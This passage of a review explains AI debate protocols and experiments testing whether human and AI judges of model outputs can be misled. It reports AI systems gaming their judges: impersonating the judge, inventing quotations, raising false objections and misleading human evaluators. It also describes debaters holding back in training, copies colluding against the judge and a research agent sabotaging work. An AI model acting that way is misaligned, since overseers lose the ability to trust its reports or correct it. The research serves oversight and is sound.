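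*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a protocol that removes both limits. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Everyone agrees in advance how the subclaims determine the conclusion. Bob wins immediately if he can show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and Alice divides that one in the same way. After a fixed number of levels, the judge rules on the last subclaim.

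Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If there is really no majority, she must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support. That is at least a quarter of her list, so if Bob checks one paper from it at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding an error. But if Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single wrong one would reverse the result, and Bob's chance of finding it is only 1 in 50.

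The sensitivity of these two arguments is 4 and 50, the inverse of Bob's chance. If every level has a sensitivity of at most ρ and there are d levels, then

probability that one debate catches a lie ≥ 1/ρᵈ

The table applies this minimum to three kinds of argument, each with three levels.

| Alice's argument at each level | Sensitivity | Chance that one debate catches a lie | Debates for a 95% chance | Claims at the lowest level |
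|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of 99 papers agree | About 4 | 1 in 64 | About 190 | 970,000 |
| 50 of 99 papers agree | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | About 374,000 | 970,000 |
| 1,000 steps must all be true | 1,000 | 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | 1 billion |

When two-thirds of the papers agree, 190 debates can replace 970,000 checks, but random debates take more work than checking every step if 1,000 steps must all be true. A developer would therefore set the sensitivity limit far below 1,000, and Alice would lose immediately even if every step were true. Like prover-estimator debate, this protocol rejects the 1,000-step argument instead of finding its false step. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it uses only people's verdicts and no information about how they reach them.

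The guarantee now holds for each question separately. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. Bob doesn't have to know which subclaim is false or how Alice plays. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than in prover-estimator debate.

In return, an honest Alice has to find an argument that stays under the sensitivity limit at every level, and the judge has to be right about the subclaims at the bottom. The protocol repeats the debate many times and rejects Alice's answer if she loses once. If the judge made one random mistake in every 100 verdicts, a protocol with 190 debates would reject an honest Alice's answer 85% of the time.

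### What training has to achieve

These proofs describe debaters who play well, but a developer also has to show that training produces such debaters. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what this would take in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works on each question in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, and the developer then resets the data centre.

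Training has to bring the debaters close to an equilibrium, a state in which neither could do much better by changing its policy. Irving and colleagues worried that training might cycle instead. Once both debaters are honest, they may forget how to expose lies, so one can start lying again and win for a while. Irving and colleagues also had no proof that debaters who play almost perfectly are almost always honest.

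Debate allows for models that argue dishonestly, but it still needs them to try their best in training, which includes exploring enough. A model can learn only from moves it tries, so a debater could avoid a good counterargument to keep training from reinforcing it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. One test they suggest is to freeze Alice and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, she was probably not holding back. They say nobody yet knows how to guarantee enough exploration, which they consider a major gap in their case.

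The human judgments also have to be largely free of shared biases, so Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that involve value judgments. Some truths may be hard to defend step by step, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which project will work. A debater might also use a word with different meanings in different subclaims. Cross-examination would reveal this, but prover-estimator debate would not.

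Finally, the setting has to tolerate some errors. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a session, 0.1% of its actions are harmful, and sabotage requires five harmful actions. If harmful actions occur at random, the agent takes five or more in about 0.4% of sessions. But an agent that could choose when to act harmfully might take no harmful actions for 99 sessions and 100 in the next, with the same average.

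To prevent this, Buhl and colleagues propose using debate on every action and continuing to retrain the agent while it is in use. Resetting the data centre should also stop the agent from carrying plans from one session to the next, though they warn that copies of one model might coordinate without communicating. They conclude that the case is not strong with current techniques. It also doesn't apply where a few bad actions could do great harm.

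### Debaters who cooperate against the judge

All these protocols work only if Bob tries to beat Alice. But developers often train both debaters as copies of one model, and the copies can cooperate without winning less often. If both give the same false answer and neither challenges it, each wins about half the time, just as two equally good honest debaters would.

The agreement should still be unstable, because a debater who exposed the lie would win every time. Irving and colleagues argue that even debaters who remember earlier debates gain nothing from cooperating in a zero-sum game. But training can reward a debater for breaking the agreement only if the debater sometimes tries it, so collusion can persist if neither does. Freezing Alice and training Bob further might end the agreement, if the extra training gets Bob to challenge her.

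Changing the rewards can also give debaters a reason to cooperate. Irving and colleagues warn that if both debaters are rewarded when both appear honest, they could agree on a consistent set of lies. Alice might even hack the software that runs the debate so that both of them always win. Bob could win the current debate by reporting her, but he might stay silent so that he keeps winning future debates.

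Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activity. This would make deliberate lies easy to notice, though not necessarily easy to prove to the judge. It would not help if the debater who noticed a lie preferred to keep quiet.

Buhl and colleagues warn that a model trained to imitate human judges and then used in their place could deliberately misrepresent their views, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. An auditor can look for this by having people judge some of the same debates, as Irving and colleagues proposed for measuring how closely such a model matches human judges.

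### Honest debaters with another aim

Even if Alice is honest and the judge reaches the right verdict, she can influence what else the judge believes. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice proves that it is, but she chooses evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage, which the judge was not asked to decide. Bob can't win by calling her a liar, because her answer is correct.

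This freedom exists whenever several honest arguments would win. Holland and colleagues analysed it mathematically for the 2023 protocol, in which Alice states a probability at each step and needs to be only approximately right. She can shift all her probabilities slightly up to signal one thing or down to signal another. These shifts are too small to affect who wins, but over many steps they can reveal a lot about a question outside the debate.

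As a partial remedy, they let Bob challenge the average of Alice's errors over a series of recent steps. Honest errors tend to cancel out in an average, while shifts in one direction do not. Averaging over 100 steps can reveal shifts about a tenth the size of those that checking a single step can reveal. But the judge then has to examine every step in the series, so better detection requires more of the human work that debate is meant to save. The check also works only against small, persistent shifts in the numbers, so it would not stop Alice from choosing which true facts about the bridge to mention.

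## Testing whether judges can be misled

Preference training, AI feedback and debate all depend on a judge to approve or reject answers, and even a sincere judge can be fooled. Researchers test this by showing judges answers that the researchers already know are right or wrong. The most useful measure is the false approval rate, the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts, because each false approval rewards the policy for an error.

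### Human evaluators after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder to spot. For a reading task, they hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each evaluator had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, after seeing the model's choice and its argument. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, so they had good reason to be honest.

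RLHF barely changed how often the model was right, but evaluators approved its answers more often.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False approvals, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
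| Programming, passing two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The evaluators in the first row ended up doing worse than chance, since a coin toss would get half of the reading verdicts wrong. The evaluators did not try less hard, and the programming students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model invented more convincing evidence for its reading answers, and its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the students' tests.

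Later work casts doubt on how much this reveals about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of the result to major bugs. The training code cut each story off after 482 tokens, although the stories averaged about 5,000, and the reward models received none of the story. The policy usually lacked the text it needed to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't penalise wrong answers, so training could only reward arguments that sounded good.

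When the critics gave both models the full story, switched to a newer policy and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose along with the reward. They corrected only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. The newer policy's accuracy also did not fall during training when they removed most of the story again, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. The original team argues in defence that real raters often have no time to read a long source either. The human results still show that people approve more errors from a model trained to sound right, but they are weak evidence that a well-built RLHF process produces such a model.

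People can also convince themselves of a wrong answer when nobody has trained a model to persuade them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer, knew that it was usually but not always right, and researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants were right 73% or 74% of the time, depending on their group, so they would have done about as well by always agreeing with it.

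On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, participants' research made them more confident in its answer. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. One group also received a list of things to check, written by GPT-4, but the list didn't help overall. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to help a layperson find the error.

### Early experiments with debate judges

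A debate gives the judge an opponent's objections as well as the case for an answer. In 2023, Michael and colleagues tested debate with human debaters and judges. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the set-up, in which the debaters had read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge had not. Debaters could show the judge quotations that the system certified as genuine. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy when skilled people debated, but not when GPT-4 did.

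Khan and colleagues (2024) found gains with AI debaters on the same kind of task, and making the debaters more persuasive helped the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2024) let weaker AI judges see the same material as the debaters, in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Debate still mostly beat consultancy but did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. These experiments did not train the debaters with reinforcement learning. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the first clear gain in judge accuracy from training models to debate.

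Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as models improve. They used Elo ratings, the chess system in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about 9% of games. In debates on a set of general-knowledge questions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. On another set of questions, more capable judges did hardly any better.

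They estimated that a judge 400 points weaker than the debaters would succeed 51.7% of the time, compared with 9–14% for overseers in three other games, such as finding hidden flaws in code. However, a judge who guessed between two sides would be right half the time, so the debate figure is less reassuring than the comparison suggests. The debaters also argued against each other as instructed, so the experiment doesn't cover collusion.

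### Debate as a source of reward labels

A debate is useful in training only if it helps the judge label answers correctly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its own answer without a critic. This is a fairer comparison than making an adviser defend answers it would not have given.

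The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score. This score averages the judge's performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves every answer scores badly.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 65% | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt |
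| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 29% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 59% | 1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 52% | −0.2, not significant |

In the three pairings that benefited, false approvals fell by 7 to 10 points, while the judge rejected about as many correct answers as before. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

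The two puzzle judges show that a judge didn't need to solve most of the problems itself for debate to help. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two pairings without a gain, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge did much less checking of its own once a critic had spoken. Five pairings can't establish a general rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an update the following month, added mathematics problems and described the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

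### Training against a judge

A judge that performs well in a test may do worse once a policy has trained against it, because the policy can learn to exploit the judge's systematic errors. This is called judge hacking. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes an extreme case. Late in training, one AI judge accepted 99.97% of the wrong answers that a policy had finished and 97% of the wrong answers that a length limit had cut off.

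In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a policy learned to mislead AI judges even though its reward depended on satisfying three of them at once. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while the policy's true accuracy didn't change. A fourth judge, not used in training, went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to 85%, so the policy had learned something that worked on AI judges more widely. False approvals fell to 1.2% in a sample of 128 when the judge had to commit to its own answer first. But this can only work on problems the judge can solve, and developers most need oversight on problems that are too hard for it.

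Debate did better in an experiment at Google DeepMind. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on competition mathematics, using a smaller, fixed judge to score its work. In the ordinary version, Alice wrote a solution, the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and her reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, Bob criticised the solution before the vote, and his reward was the share of unfavourable votes.

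Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of her solutions did so by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written verdicts shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With Bob, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones held roughly steady for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% when a computer checked her answers. Her accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the two extra points because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

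Kenton and colleagues nevertheless expect debate training to result in judge hacking by default unless the developer restricts the players. In early runs, Bob's criticisms grew longer and longer, and he won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error. In a concurrent study, Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics and found that accuracy rose while the critic learned to win with false objections.

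Bob learned to attack correct solutions even when his instructions told him to be honest and confirm them, as he was rewarded more when Alice lost. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words, Bob often made up quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply restored her accuracy to nearly its level with the normal judge, although she too began using capital letters and accusations.

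### People and AI models judging the same debates

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI judges directly. They recruited 507 people and used Claude Opus 4.5 to write debates on ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that such aircraft had never existed. Each person chose between two specific statements, read one debate and chose again.

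| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence after debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% (not significant) |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 told to hold true or false beliefs, debate | 52.3% | 50.8% (not significant) |

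The title overstates the contrast. People started below chance and improved, but the percentages imply that only about 90 of them judged single debates alone. Chance typically moves the result of a group that size by about 5 points, so 57.6% isn't clearly better than a coin toss. The commercial AI judges had much less room to improve, and when they weren't instructed to hold particular beliefs, they remained far more accurate than the people. Gemma, a small open model, is a better example of a judge that debate misled.

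The researchers gave some AI judges a false belief by writing it into their instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with false beliefs were right 13% of the time before reading a debate and 8% of the time afterward. This may be partly because the judges were obeying their instructions, which human participants had no reason to do.

Discussion could make groups of AI judges less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. When they were allowed to disagree, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer (26%) than a wrong one (18%). But panels of seven judges, drawn at random from five models and given different personas, improved from 58% to 64%. Human groups gained nothing from discussion after the debate, so voting worked as well and took less time.

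### Why the results differ

The disagreement comes partly from differences in what the judge can see. When debaters can quote from a story the judge hasn't read, they supply evidence as well as arguments, and even a mediocre judge can use a genuine quotation. When the judge can see everything, debate helps only if it improves the judge's checking. Results also depend on what debate is compared with. A judge who trusts an adviser assigned the wrong answer half the time will be right only half the time, so debate easily looks good by comparison. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges do better than they did with a frontier model that simply gave its own answer.

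Judges differ in how readily they flag a solution, as well as in ability. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), AI judges looked for solutions that reached the right answer while avoiding the reasoning a problem was meant to test. On the same 300 solutions, Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26%, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46%. Judges also missed more of these shortcuts on problems they could not solve themselves. Changing the judge or the difficulty of the task can therefore change the result of the same protocol.

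Finally, most of the experiments tested judges on debaters that had not trained against them. The results are weak evidence of how accurate a judge would be after a debater had trained against it for thousands of steps.

### When people share a blind spot

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a form of debate that tolerates some of the mistakes human judges share. The method assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but not that anyone knows which ones.

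Bob first chooses a rule that marks up to a share ε of all possible questions. If the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the human answer with any other. Alice can win only if her argument would survive errors on any set of questions of that size. Bob can win by marking a single question if her case rests on one expert judgment, but he may not be able to mark enough questions if it rests on many separate judgments. This result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

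The protocol also depends on which questions the human error rate covers. Suppose people err on 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, and the debaters learn to steer half of their debates towards those questions. The judge is then wrong in half of the debates, even though people still err on only 1% of ordinary questions. A developer can record which questions trained debaters ask, but still has to assume a limit on how often people get them wrong.

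In a comment on the proposal, the AI safety writer Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε by experiment, since many of the questions have no known answers to check people's answers against. Dai also doubted that enough arguments would survive. In a debate about whether a particular computer program ever stops running, for example, the relevant questions are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs. Bob could therefore mark every one of them, and Alice could win only by proving her answer without the judge's help.

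Irving replied that in some cases a larger team of experts with more time could give better answers, and comparing their answers with ordinary judgments would provide some information about ε. Otherwise, a developer could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. This would give the largest safety margin that still allows useful work, but it would not show that people's real error rate is smaller than ε.

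### Choosing a check and carrying it out

Even a well-designed check fails if the person carrying it out makes a mistake. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) sets separate limits on how often a check lets a false claim pass and how often a person performs it incorrectly. In the paper's protocol, a person asks an AI model for details of its argument and checks them one at a time. The person accepts the claim once enough checks pass and rejects it if any check fails.

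Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule meets all 20 of its requirements, but the schedule breaks one. Checking one requirement at random finds the violation 1 time in 20. Bringing the chance of missing it below 5% takes 59 such checks, so checking all 20 in turn would be quicker. Random checks save work only when a false claim would fail many of them.

The table assumes that a false claim would fail half of the possible checks, that the model answers every request adequately, and that a person makes a mistake in either 2% or 10% of checks.

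| Checks required | False claim accepted (2% errors) | True claim accepted (2% errors) | False claim accepted (10% errors) | True claim accepted (10% errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 98% | 55% | 90% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 90% | 5.0% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 82% | 0.3% | 35% |

More checks protect against false claims but give a careless person more chances to reject a true one. They also tire people, which raises the error rate. Splitting a long argument into small checks therefore helps only if each check becomes easy enough to offset the added number of checks. Zhang and colleagues used AI models as verifiers in their simulations, so developers would still have to measure human error rates on their own tasks.

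### A test with planted errors

A developer can test a judge before relying on it, and keep testing during training, by planting errors whose location is known.

1. Collect correct solutions and solutions with a known error, on the subjects the judge will handle.
2. Have the policy argue for each wrong answer, first plainly and then as persuasively as it can.
3. Record how often the judge approves wrong answers, rejects right ones, and names the planted error.
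4. Train the policy against the judge, then have it write new arguments for the same wrong answers and repeat the measurements.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides suitable material for the collection, with long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or marked its errors. The marks matter because a judge can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason, such as its tone, which a policy can easily learn to change. A developer using published material should also add some new errors, in case the judge has seen the answers in training.

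The developer can vary persuasion by having the policy write one argument for each wrong answer, then write 32 for each and keep the one the judge scores highest. Right answers need the same treatment, or the judge could pass the test by distrusting any persuasive argument. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* used a similar precaution when testing 20 AI models as judges of simulated legal cases. It assigned advocates to sides at random, so that the merits of the cases could not explain a judge's preference for one advocate.

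Some AI judges change their verdict when they see the same material twice, which can hide or imitate a reaction to a planted error. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) gives a correction for tests in which the error ought to change the verdict:

share of errors overlooked = (share of verdicts unchanged − share that change by chance) / (1 − 2 × share that change by chance)

If 15% of verdicts stay the same after the developer plants an error, and 10% change when nothing has changed, the judge overlooks about 6% of the errors, or (0.15 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10).

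The policy has to write new arguments after training because a fixed AI judge will give much the same verdicts on the old ones. Suppose the judge approves 20% of 400 wrong answers before training and 35% afterwards. Chance typically moves the difference by about 3 points, so a rise of 15 points is clear evidence of judge hacking. The rise would be easy to miss in the judge's overall accuracy, which falls by only 1.5 points if 90% of the policy's ordinary answers are right and the judge treats the right ones as before.

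Human judges should have the same time and tools in the test as in real use, and none should see the same question twice. The developer should also include judges, whether people or models, that played no part in training, since a policy that learns to fool one judge may fool others. By repeating the test at intervals, the developer can see when false approvals begin to rise and return to the last version of the policy from before the rise.
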